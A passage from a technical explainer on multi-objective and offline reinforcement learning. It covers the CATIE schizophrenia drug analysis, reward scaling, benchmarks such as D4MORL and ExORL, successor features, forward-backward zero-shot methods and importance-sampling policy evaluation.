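With three rewards, the possible weightings fill a triangle, and the straight pieces become flat regions inside it. A standard algorithm from computational geometry divides the triangle into smaller ones. The number of pieces grows at the same rate as with two rewards. For more than three rewards, the paper gives the theory but no practical algorithm.

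### The schizophrenia trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), an 18-month study of drugs for schizophrenia. In phase 1, the trial gave most patients one of five drugs at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients could stop taking their drug at any monthly visit and move to phase 2, where the choice of drugs depended on why they had stopped. If the side effects had been unacceptable, they received one of four drugs at random. If the drug had not worked, they had an even chance of receiving clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors keep as a last resort, or one of three others.

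The rewards measured symptoms, body mass index and quality of life when the patient left the study. The researchers converted each measurement to a percentile of the patients' scores at the start of the study, and reversed the scale where lower was better. The state consisted of the patient's symptom percentile on entering the phase and background facts such as recent hospitalization.

They also looked for drugs that were not best for any combination of symptom level and δ and so could be ruled out for everyone. In an illustration with ten actions, one action was best only in a small region in the middle, so checking the extremes of the two scales is not enough. With a single state measurement, an action that is best anywhere must be best either at an extreme or at a point where three actions tie, so the algorithm checks the ties for all 120 sets of three actions.

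With symptoms and body weight as the two rewards, the results were:

| Patients | Best for symptoms alone | Best for body weight alone | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting phase 1 | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine, perphenazine |
| Phase 2, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms were mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |
| Phase 2, after an ineffective drug | Clozapine | One of the other three | None |

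The last group was small, so the researchers treated the three alternatives to clozapine as a single action. The findings for body weight match earlier research on these drugs.

Adding quality of life as a third reward changed little for patients with average symptoms. With the weight on body mass index fixed, shifting the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life usually didn't change the recommended drug, probably because patients whose symptoms are under control also live better. Quetiapine was again never best in phase 2 after side effects. In phase 1, however, the researchers could no longer rule out any drug for all patients. A third reward can only add to the drugs that are best for someone, because setting its weight to zero gives back every two-reward mixture.

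The analysis doesn't measure uncertainty or correct for bias from missing data, although the team's earlier single-reward analysis of the trial did both. A drug that was "never best" could therefore have been a very close second for many patients, or have ranked below the others because of random variation. This result isn't enough reason to stop offering quetiapine.

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, addressed part of this problem. Their method keeps several actions when the expected outcomes differ too little to matter, instead of always naming a single best one. It also allows decision makers' preferences to change over time and rewards to be combined in ways other than weighted sums. On the CATIE data, it left doctors and patients with more options.

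### Scaling, and why a grid can miss an action

A value of δ has meaning only once the analyst has fixed the units of the rewards. At δ = 0.5, one unit of r₁ is worth one unit of r₀, and at δ = 0.75 it is worth three. If the rewards are percentiles, equal weights trade one percentile point of symptoms for one of body weight, which people can at least discuss. If they are raw numbers, one reward can count for much more than the other even when the weights are equal. In the help-assistant log, asking first raises the solved rate by 10 percentage points and lowers the thumbs-up rate by 2, so it remains the better choice until thumbs-up has 83% of the weight. If the company counts each thumbs-up as ten points, that threshold falls to 33%.

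To show how badly this can go, Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-weight reward by 50 and repeated the analysis for patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. The same three drugs were each best for some weighting, in the same order, but two of them were now best only in very small ranges close to δ = 0. In general, if the best action changes at δ and the analyst multiplies r₁ by k, the change moves to:

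δ′ = δ / (δ + k(1 − δ))

With k = 50, the best of the four treatments changes at δ = 0.015 and 0.057 instead of 0.43 and 0.75. An analyst who tried only δ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would find D at zero and A everywhere else, and would miss C, which was best for nearly a third of the original range. The exact method still finds C, and the analyst can see from the tiny range where C is best that the rewards need rescaling.

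### One network that takes the weights as input

For long sequences of decisions or complex states, researchers train a neural network that takes the state and the preference weights as input. A user sets the weights after training, and the network chooses actions based on them. The network handles weighted sums of the listed rewards. Other rewards need a different kind of model, described in a later section.

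*Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, the standard benchmark for this problem. It has 1.8 million episodes from six simulated robot tasks with two or three conflicting rewards, such as speed and energy saving. The episodes came from large sets of policies an earlier algorithm had trained for different weightings, and each episode is stored with the weights its policy was following. The policies act normally in the expert data, but their actions are randomly disturbed 65% of the time in the amateur data.

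Zhu and colleagues' own method, PEDA, learns by imitation. A network is trained to predict the logged action from the state, the weights and the total of each reward collected in the rest of the episode. To use the trained network, someone supplies the weights and a target total for each reward. Setting every target to its maximum fails because no logged episode reached all the maximums at once, so a separate model estimates which totals are realistic for the chosen weights. Zhu and colleagues also found that a network tended to ignore weights supplied as a separate input, and solved this by attaching them to every state, action and target.

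They scored each method mainly by hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area covered by the points that at least one policy matches or beats on both rewards. For treatments A, C and D, measured from zero, it is 0.38, and without C it would be 0.26. The table shows the version of PEDA that did best overall and a version of CQL (the pessimistic method from the previous section) that also receives the weights. Units differ between rows.

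| Task | Expert data: logging policies | PEDA | CQL | Amateur data: logging policies | PEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.32 | 6.41 | 5.76 | 5.61 | 6.07 |
| Cheetah | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.63 | 5.68 | 5.77 |
| Hopper | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.33 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| Hopper, three rewards | 3.73 | 3.42 | 0.78 | 3.09 | 2.77 |
| Swimmer | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.79 |
| Walker | 5.21 | 5.14 | 3.21 | 4.99 | 4.98 |

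On expert data, PEDA reached between 92% and 101% of the logging policies' hypervolume. One network therefore replaced a set of up to 2,445 policies with little loss, but it mostly reproduced trade-offs that the log already contained. PEDA also depends on stored weights, which few real logs have, and a log from a single policy doesn't contain a range of trade-offs.

*Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for stored weights. A network estimates a separate Q-value for each reward, and the policy maximises the weighted sum of these values minus a penalty for departing from the logged actions. This penalty causes a new problem when the log mixes preferences. For example, it pulls a policy that should run fast towards actions logged from a policy that was saving energy, even though they are bad examples for it.

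The researchers measured this on two of the D4MORL datasets by training one policy for each reward alone. When they used all the data, the two policies behaved almost the same, and both did worse than the logging policies. Performance improved as they removed the episodes whose stored weights differed most from the target.

When a log doesn't include the weights, Lin and colleagues estimate them from the rewards each episode collected. If an episode collected 30 points of one reward and 10 of the other, they treat its weights as 0.75 and 0.25. They report results that match or beat PEDA's on D4MORL. They also report strong results on logs from policies with one fixed preference, which are closer to what most companies and hospitals have. To set the strength of the penalty for each weighting, the method needs a few episodes collected after deployment in addition to the log.

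Users may also be unable to state their preferences as numerical weights. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead adapts a policy to those preferences using a small amount of data, and performs as well as methods that are given the weights. Fine-tuning an imitation policy on the same data barely changed its behaviour.

Newer methods mainly improve how a policy handles weightings that are missing from the log. *MODULI* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which generates behaviour by gradually removing noise. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method called FP2. Both use versions of D4MORL with 30% of the data removed, leaving gaps in the range of weights. On the expert data, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than MODULI in 11 of 12 comparisons,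 but the differences were small. Over all 36 comparisons, including those on amateur data, the median gain in hypervolume was 0.98%. FP2's policies also covered the trade-off curve more evenly, with a median gain of 29%.

Yang and colleagues explain that the quality of the logged data limits hypervolume. On the cheetah task, for example, FP2 and the logging policies both score 5.79, so there is little left to gain. Much of FP2's improvement comes from a second round of training on only the best episodes, those that few or no other logged episodes beat on every reward. When the researchers replaced FP2's network with an ordinary diffusion model, the second round also helped and the new model did about as well as FP2, so the choice of episodes mattered more than the type of model.

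*Pareto-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) found a similar limit in a related problem, where an algorithm is given a fixed set of solutions with their scores and has to propose better ones. On the reinforcement learning tasks, no method improved on the best trade-offs already in the dataset.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) uses hospital records to compare three multi-objective methods with three that combine survival and length of stay using fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Nobody could run these policies on patients, so the comparison relies on two off-policy evaluation methods.

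### What weighted sums leave out

Some reasonable compromises are not best under any weighting. Suppose a fifth treatment, E, scores 0.6 for relief and 0.4 for mildness. No other treatment beats E on both, but no value of δ selects it. E comes closest at δ = 0.43, where it scores 0.51 and both C and D score 0.54. On a plot of the treatments, E lies inside the rubber band, in a dent between C and D called a non-convex part of the trade-off curve.

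Missing E matters only if averages are not enough. Tossing a coin between C and D gives an average relief of 0.65 and an average mildness of 0.40 across many patients, which beats E. But each patient gets only one of the two treatments, and someone who needs a relief of at least 0.55 and a mildness of at least 0.35 would get both from E but not from C or D.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with a small decision problem that has three actions. Totals of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on the two rewards reproduce the paper's numbers. A weighted sum always favors one of the lopsided actions, because the balanced action scores 4 under any weighting and the better of the other two scores at least 5. If the goal is to maximize the product of the two totals in each episode, the balanced action is best, with a product of 16 compared with 9 for the others. If the goal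 is to maximize the product of the two average totals, the best policy picks each lopsided action half the time, which gives averages of (5, 5) and a product of 25.

Goals like these break the Bellman equation in its usual form, because the worth of a further reward depends on how much the agent has already collected. Kim and colleagues restore it by relabelling the log. If F is the function that scores an episode's totals and R is what the agent has collected so far, the new reward for a step is:

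F(R + r) − F(R)

For example, if F is the square root and the agent has 9 points, a further 7 points count as 4 − 3 = 1. Over an episode, the new rewards add up to F of the final totals. The best action depends on R, so R becomes part of the state. The log then has to cover different running totals as well as different states and actions, which becomes harder with every added reward.

Their algorithm can pursue balance within each episode, balance on average, or a combination of the two. In a simulation where a taxi had two groups of passengers, balance within each episode led it to serve both groups every time, while balance on average led it to serve one group per episode and vary which one. Goals beyond weighted sums can still reward unintended behavior. On the walker task, the researchers rewarded a measure of distance per unit of effort, and with one setting the robot adopted a low crouch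 and fell in 21.3% of episodes. Adding a term for staying upright reduced falls to 1.7% of episodes.

Setting minimum levels is a simpler way to reach treatments like E. If mildness must be at least 0.4 and relief should be as high as possible, E is the best single treatment. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models this way, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. People may find it easier to set a minimum level of safety than to choose a weight for it, such as 0.3.

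These alternatives take more computation, and Lizotte and colleagues kept to weighted sums partly for that reason and partly because a weight has a plain meaning as an exchange rate. The problem is especially hard when policies cannot choose actions at random. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether any policy that always takes the same action in the same state reaches a given trade-off is NP-complete, even with two rewards and a fully known decision process. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time.

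## Preparing one model for rewards not yet written

All the training methods so far start from rewards that the analyst has already written. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a model trains on a log that contains no rewards and receives a reward function afterwards. The strict definition in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) allows only elementary computations after the reward function arrives, with no further training or planning. Ideally, the model's policy does nearly as well as one trained on the same log with that reward function.

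Preparing for rewards not yet written would be easy with unlimited computation, because one could list every possible reward to some precision and train a policy for each. Practical methods instead use what tasks have in common. For example, someone who has learned to get from a to b and from b to c already knows most of what it takes to get from a to c.

### Successor features

Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of a few features of a step, such as whether a robot picked up a can and whether it picked up a bottle. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of a policy as the expected discounted totals of those features:

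ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ]

Here φ₁ is the list of feature values at the first step, φ₂ at the second, and so on. If the reward is φ · w, where w lists the weight of each feature, then the value of an action is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The totals depend on the policy and the environment but not on w, so the analyst can compute them before anyone chooses the weights. Take two policies, one that mostly collects cans and one that mostly collects bottles:

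| Weights (cans, bottles) | Policy 1, with totals (3, 1) | Policy 2, with totals (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 |

Each feature has its own Bellman equation, in which the feature takes the place of the reward. An analyst can therefore learn the totals with ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which have the usual trouble with actions that the log rarely contains. (A later section uses successor features only to evaluate policies.)

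### Combining stored policies

The table only shows which stored policy is better from the starting point. Generalised policy improvement, also from Barreto and colleagues, combines the policies. In every state, the agent uses the new weights to compute the value of each action under each stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

With weights of (1, 1), policy 2 starts ahead, 5 to 4, so the robot heads for the bottles. Once it has collected them, the remaining totals might be (0, 0) under policy 2 and (2, 0) under policy 1. The robot then follows policy 1 and picks up two more cans, reaching a combined total that neither policy would have achieved alone.

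If every stored value is accurate to within ε, the combined policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best stored policy in any state. When the stored policies are each optimal for some set of weights, Barreto and colleagues also bound the distance from the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · distance + ε)

The distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights with a stored policy, and φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector. If γ is 0.9, φ_max is 1, the values are exact and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 2. A library of policies therefore works best for rewards close to those it was built for.

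In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects, and the value of each type of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, the method earned more than twice as much reward as an earlier way of reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The agent kept collecting data throughout, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work with a fixed log.

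*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features, and shows that actual rewards can serve as the features. An analyst who already has a list of candidate rewards can therefore train one policy for each, record every policy's total for each listed reward, and then act on any mixture of them immediately. The resulting policy may be worse than the best one for that mixture, which the exact method in the previous section would find.

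### Forward-backward representations

Successor features leave open where the features come from. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid the choice by predicting visits to states. For a given policy, the successor measure M(s, a, x) is the expected discounted number of visits to state x after taking action a in state s. The value of an action under a reward r that depends on the state is then:

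Q(s, a) = Σₓ M(s, a, x) · r(x)

For example, if an action leads to 2.5 expected visits to a state with a reward of 1 and 0.8 visits to a state with a reward of −1, its value is 1.7. Storing M directly takes too much space. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the table for one policy has 5 million entries, and each policy needs its own table.

The forward-backward (FB) method approximates all these tables with two neural networks, each of which outputs a list of d numbers:

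M(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) · ρ(x)

ρ(x) is the share of the log that state x makes up, and z is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it in words, the forward network F summarises where an action leads under the chosen policy, and the backward network B summarises the possible routes to a state. With d at 50, two tables of F and B values for one policy would need 300,000 entries instead of 5 million.

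Substituting this approximation into the formula for Q gives F(s, a, z) multiplied by the average of r(x) · B(x) over the log. That average is the task vector for the reward:

z = average of r(x) · B(x)

In every state, the policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, which is the policy's own Q-value for the reward. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value under its own Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation's condition for optimality. If the two networks were exact, the policy would be optimal for any reward.

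Suppose d is 2 and the analyst labels four states:

| B(x) | Reward | Reward × B(x) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The average of the last column is z = (0.75, 0.25). If F, given this z, outputs (4, 0) for one action and (1, 6) for another, the actions' values are 3.0 and 2.25, so the agent takes the first.

Training needs only logged steps. The algorithm draws a step (s, a, s′), an unrelated state x from the log, and a random z. It moves F(s, a, z) · B(x) towards γ times the same product for s′ and the action the policy for z would take there. It also raises F(s, a, z) · B(s′), because the step reached s′. Since the policy may choose an action that the log doesn't contain, FB has the same extrapolation problem as ordinary offline Q-learning.

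### Using the model

Once the networks are trained, an analyst labels a random sample of logged states with the new reward, computes the task vector and runs the policy. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses 5,120 labeled states per task, and *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) normally uses 10,000. The sample must follow the same distribution as the log used to train the networks. If the analyst labels only the interesting moments, those moments count for too much in the average.

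Successor-feature methods find the vector by linearly regressing the reward on the features. With 50 features, fewer than about 50 labels leave the vector undetermined, and Nakshbandi and colleagues warn that the fit is still very sensitive to noise when the labels number in the low hundreds.

For some tasks the analyst needs no labels. The task vector for reaching a state x is B(x). For the task of reaching one state while avoiding others, Touati and Ollivier subtract a multiple of the forbidden states' B vectors from the target's. For the task of reaching the nearer of two targets, they add the two B vectors. An agent trained only to reach single goals couldn't do either of these tasks afterwards.

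If the analyst knows that every later reward will depend on only part of the state, B can take just that part as input. For the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position. The model could then handle any reward based on position, including ones that are not weighted sums of the coordinates.

### Where the approximation enters

The promise to handle all rewards holds only if d is large enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 5,000 in the example above and infinite for a robot with continuous movements. For any smaller d, some rewards exist for which the error in the estimated values is arbitrarily large. Touati and colleagues had made a related point, that FB and successor features both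 guarantee optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. (Covering every reward also takes far more data, as an earlier section explained.)

A small d most often causes blurring, where the model preserves which regions of the state space lead to which but loses local detail. In a maze with d set to 25, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped right next to its goal. A reward that is uncorrelated with every component of B has a task vector of zero, so the model treats it as no reward.

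Training error adds to this. If the networks' error in the predicted visits, relative to ρ, averages at most ε, the policy's value is within 3ε · r_max/(1 − γ) of the best, where r_max is the largest reward. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the networks predict a quantity that averages 100, and the policy's value can also be as high as 100. An ε of 0.01 then keeps the value within 3 of the best, but an ε of 1, still only 1% of the average, gives a bound of 300, which is too loose to guarantee anything. Practical networks are unlikely to be accurate enough for this bound to help, so the case for FB depends on experiments.

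The networks may also fail to converge. F predicts where a policy leads, but F also defines the policy, so each change to F changes what F has to predict. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard convergence proof doesn't apply, and whether FB always converges remains open. They trained it for 100,000 updates on a problem with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. An error of 0.04 remained in the predicted visit ratios, but the policies were close to optimal, with a KL divergence of about 0.01.

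The alternative, one-step FB, removes the circularity by predicting visits under the logging policy alone, then choosing the actions that look best under those predictions. In the same small problem, its errors fell below one in a million. But it improves on the logging policy only once, so it can miss a good policy that takes several rounds to find.

Zheng and colleagues also used a check that works without knowing the right answer. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it shouldn't change the policy if all episodes have the same length. An analyst can compute task vectors for the original and altered rewards and see whether the policies match.

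### What the benchmarks show

In the first tests, from 2021, agents had to reach chosen places. In Ms. Pacman, where any of 148 positions could be the goal, an FB agent matched one that learned with Hindsight Experience Replay, the goal-relabelling method from the first section. Both agents collected their own data.

In 2022, Touati and colleagues moved to fixed logs, testing on 13 simulated robot tasks. They compared FB with ten versions of successor features, each with a different way of learning the features. FB did best, and with a good log it reached 85% of the score of TD3 trained separately for each reward. Among the learned features, only Laplacian eigenfunctions, which describe the large-scale layout of the state space, did consistently well.

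Two benchmarks now dominate. ExORL, the exploratory data from the earlier section on coverage, tests movements such as walking and jumping, with a maximum score of 1,000 per task. Its rewards are closely related. According to Jeen and colleagues, the two-legged walker's standing task rewards straight legs and an upright body, and its walking and running tasks add a reward for forward speed. OGBench tests whether agents reach goals, for example by steering a four-legged robot through a maze or moving cubes with a robot arm.

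Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same method on the same robot. These are average scores for FB on ExORL:

| Robot | Zheng and colleagues | *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* | Nakshbandi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 809 | 812 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 459 | 673 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 441 | 596 |

The papers differ in their tasks, settings and implementations. Zheng and colleagues noticed such inconsistencies in earlier work and reimplemented every method themselves. In their tests, switching from FB to one-step FB raised the quadruped's score from 246 to 645 and the cheetah's from 271 to 378, but lowered the walker's from 400 to 379. But Nakshbandi and colleagues got 596 on the quadruped with FB, so 645 is only a small gain over their result. Gains within one paper are more informative than the scores themselves, although a weak baseline can inflate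 the gains.

The largest systems are called behavioural foundation models. One of them, FB-CPR, controls a simulated human body with a 358-number state and 69 controls. Its training combined FB with recordings of human movement, which pushed its policies towards natural motion. To copy a recorded movement, it computes a new task vector at every step by averaging B over the next few frames of the recording. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* improved its results by searching for better task vectors, without retraining the model. FB-CPR gathered experience in simulation during training, so its success doesn't show that a fixed log would have been enough.

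### Training on tasks that matter

During training, most methods draw task vectors at random from all directions. Bendib and colleagues argue that most of these vectors describe tasks on which every achievable policy scores about the same, so the model learns little from them. They prove that the average variance in scores between policies is the total variance of their feature totals divided by d, the number of dimensions in the task vector. If policies differ along five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, their scores on a random task have an average variance of 0.1 when d is 50 and 0.005 when d is 1,000.

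A larger d can express more rewards but weakens the training signal. One method addresses this by taking task vectors from the log. It cuts logged episodes into pieces of random length, adds up the discounted features in each piece and uses the direction of the total as a task. A simple statistical model fitted to these directions then generates new ones. On three ExORL robots, with several ways of learning the features, this method beat ordinary sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and raised scores by 20% on average. With ordinary sampling, scores for the walker and cheetah collapsed as d rose to 750 and beyond, while scores with the new method stayed fairly stable.

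Mixing random tasks back in generally made results worse. Leaving them out suits later rewards that favour behaviour like that in the log, as benchmark tasks do, but the model will have had little training for a reward that favours behaviour rare in the log.

### Imprecise task vectors

Even a good model can receive the wrong task vector, z. The average that defines z depends mostly on the states that are common in the log, but the states that matter for a task may be rare. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* illustrates this with a ring-shaped area where most of the logged positions lie near the inner edge. When the rewards formed a square, a cross or two circles, the reward implied by the usual task vector was a smooth blur.

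The paper corrects this with importance weights. The weights in earlier sections compared action probabilities, but these compare how often two policies visit the same state and action. Averaging F over the starting states gives a vector W, and the weight of a logged step is:

w(s, a) ≈ (1 − γ) · W · B(s, a)

The two FB networks therefore already provide the weights for every policy in the family, without requiring an estimate of how the logging policy chose its actions. The algorithm searches for the z with the highest weighted reward on the log, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the starting vector. In the ring example, this search recovered the shapes.

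On 16 ExORL tasks, the average score rose 5.9%, from 592.5 to 627.2. The paper reports 10%, which is the average of the tasks' separate percentage gains and is raised considerably by one gain of 52%. On OGBench, success rose from 45% to 47%. Running the search for more steps tended to lower performance slightly, probably because the search began to exploit errors in the weights.

Rare rewards cause a different problem. When fewer than 1% of states have a reward, 10,000 labels include fewer than 100 that aren't zero, and a regression on 50 features will find some chance correlations. Nakshbandi and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that makes each state activate only a few features strongly. They applied it to TD-JEPA, a successor-feature method that learns its features by predicting their future values:

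| Benchmark | TD-JEPA | With the sparsity penalty | FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL, average score | 661 | 714 | 648 |
| OGBench, average success | 38.0% | 48.4% | 39.0% |

The penalty improved the average in all 13 groups of tasks. The inferred rewards also peaked more sharply at the goal. The advantage stayed about the same with more than 10,000 labels, so extra labelling would not have replaced the penalty. Other methods still did better in four groups. With a single cube, for instance, an older method succeeded 79% of the time and the sparse method 46%.

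### Long tasks

Predictions of which states a policy will visit become less reliable further into the future. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2026) uses a high-level policy to pick a subgoal and a low-level policy to move towards it.

To rate a subgoal, they need the value of heading there first and then pursuing the real reward. They prove that ordinary successor measures are enough to calculate this value. The expected discount on arrival at subgoal x from state s is M(s, x)/M(x, x), where M is the successor measure of the policy that heads for x. If the trip takes exactly 10 steps and γ is 0.99, the ratio is about 0.90. The value of the detour is then the reward collected on the way plus 0.90 times the value from x onwards.

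The table shows how often a four-legged robot reached its goal in OGBench mazes. HIQL is a two-level method designed only for reaching goals.

| Maze | FB | FB with a high-level policy added | New method | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47% | 50% | 87% | 93% |
| Large | 21% | 20% | 66% | 73% |
| Giant | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| With teleporters | 25% | 13% | 40% | 42% |

Adding subgoals to an ordinary FB model hardly helped, and swapping parts between models showed that the FB model's low-level policy was the main cause. The new method also changes how the model learns. It still reached 70% in the medium maze without its high-level policy, so only part of the gain comes from the subgoals. The new method had the best average score when the researchers placed rewards and penalties in several regions of the two largest mazes. No method reliably reached a distant goal in the giant maze.

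### Rewards and logs that no vector can fix

Some rewards cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of a given set of features. Suppose the help assistant's features are "solved" and "number of messages", and the company later wants to reward problems solved within three messages. One policy solves every problem in five messages. Another also solves every problem, but takes one message half the time and nine the other half. Both average (1, 5) on the two features, so any weights give them the same value, yet the new reward averages 0 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second. An FB model whose state includes the message count could in principle distinguish them if d were large enough to keep the detail.

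An analyst can check for this problem before using the policy. The task vector implies a reward for every state, and these implied rewards can be compared with the labels on states that weren't used to compute the vector. A poor match means the model is optimizing a different reward, but even with a good match, the policy may be bad at earning the reward.

Narrow logs limit every method here, although the tests by Jeen and colleagues described earlier showed that pessimism can reduce the damage. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes two pessimistic versions of FB in its comparisons, one that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions and one that lowers the predicted visits.

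### Compared with training afresh

Training from scratch for each of 20 candidate rewards takes 20 full runs, while a zero-shot model takes one longer run and 20 quick calculations. Nakshbandi and colleagues ran their experiments on single high-end graphics processors, so a small team could manage the long run. The zero-shot model also needs fewer labels. Their ExORL logs had 3 million steps per robot, and 10,000 labels cover a third of one percent of those steps. Needing fewer labels helps when people or a paid model do the labelling, but makes little difference when the reward is a formula.

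Training a new policy for each reward usually gives better results on that reward. Bendib and colleagues use separately trained TD3 policies as their target, and their method narrows the gap to them. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that a model prepared for every reward may not be the best for a particular one. They suggest fine-tuning it by adding a correction to its Q-values and training the correction on real rewards.

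Training a separate model for each reward is simpler and safer when there are only a few rewards and they are already written down. A zero-shot model makes more sense when the rewards will keep changing, or when the analyst wants to see roughly what dozens of them lead to before training properly on a few. In the second case, a reward may produce a bad policy only because the features express it badly, so the analyst should check the implied rewards before dropping it. All the evidence for these methods comes from simulated robots, mazes and games, not from logs of conversations or medical treatment.

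## Estimating how a policy would score under each reward

Training on a log produces policies that have never been run. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of such a policy (the target policy) from a log collected by another policy. With several candidate rewards, an analyst needs a table of estimates with a row for each policy and a column for each reward, because a policy trained for one reward may do well or badly on the others. The work needed to fill in the table depends on which parts of each estimate involve the reward.

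Q-values from training are a poor way to fill in the table. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) trained 96 policies for a simulated version of sepsis treatment, varying the network size and the length of training, and ranked them by their Q-values. The rank correlation with true performance was below 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They recommend setting aside part of the log before training, then evaluating the policies on that part.

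### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance sampling counts each logged episode more or less heavily according to how likely the target policy was to produce it:

value ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

Here n is the number of episodes, Rᵢ is the total discounted reward in episode i, and wᵢ is the episode's importance weight, the product of its action-probability ratios. The estimate is right on average if the logging probabilities are correct, the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would take, and no unrecorded factor affected both the actions and the outcomes.

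The reward appears only in Rᵢ, so one set of weights per policy serves every reward. In the help-assistant log, each of the 200 "ask" conversations has a weight of 5 under "always ask". Of these, 140 ended with the problem solved, which gives 5 × 140 / 1,000 = 0.70. Multiplying the same weights by the other two outcomes fills in the rest of the row:

| Target policy | Solved | Later messages | Thumbs-up |
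|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask first | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| Always answer at once | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Do each half the time | 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.04 |

As the first section showed, the preferred policy changes with the reward.

The estimate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.055, and much of that error comes from an avoidable source. Suppose that by chance the assistant had asked in 220 conversations instead of 200 and had still solved 70% of them. The formula would then give 0.77. Even a reward of exactly 1 for every conversation would come out as 1.10. Self-normalised importance sampling removes this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n:

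value ≈ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With 220 conversations, this still gives 0.70. It lowers the standard error to 0.032 but introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows. The improvement depends on the reward. For thumbs-up under "always ask", both versions have a standard error of about 0.012, because an error in the count matters little when the average reward is only 0.03.

With self-normalised estimates, asking scores 0.10 higher than answering on solved problems (2.7 standard errors), and answering scores 0.02 higher than asking on thumbs-up (1.4 standard errors). A company that cares about solved problems therefore has fairly good evidence for asking, but this log isn't enough to tell which policy is better for thumbs-up.

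### Longer episodes

Suppose each episode has 20 steps, the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the logging policy takes the same action with probability 0.8. All 20 actions match in 0.8²⁰, or 1.15%, of episodes, so about 12 of 1,000 logged episodes are usable, each with a weight of about 87. If 70% of episodes succeed under the target policy, the standard error is about 0.25 for the plain estimate and 0.13 for the self-normalised one. With errors this large, the log is of little use for evaluating 20-step episodes, although it would be adequate for single decisions.

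Per-decision importance sampling recovers some of the lost data by weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point:

value ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ · ρ₀:ₜ · rₜ

The term ρ₀:ₜ is the product of the probability ratios from the start through step t. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, so leaving out their ratios reduces the variance, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) credits the formula to work by Doina Precup in 2000. In the example, about 328 episodes still match after five steps and 107 after ten, so the log can give much better estimates of early rewards than of late ones.

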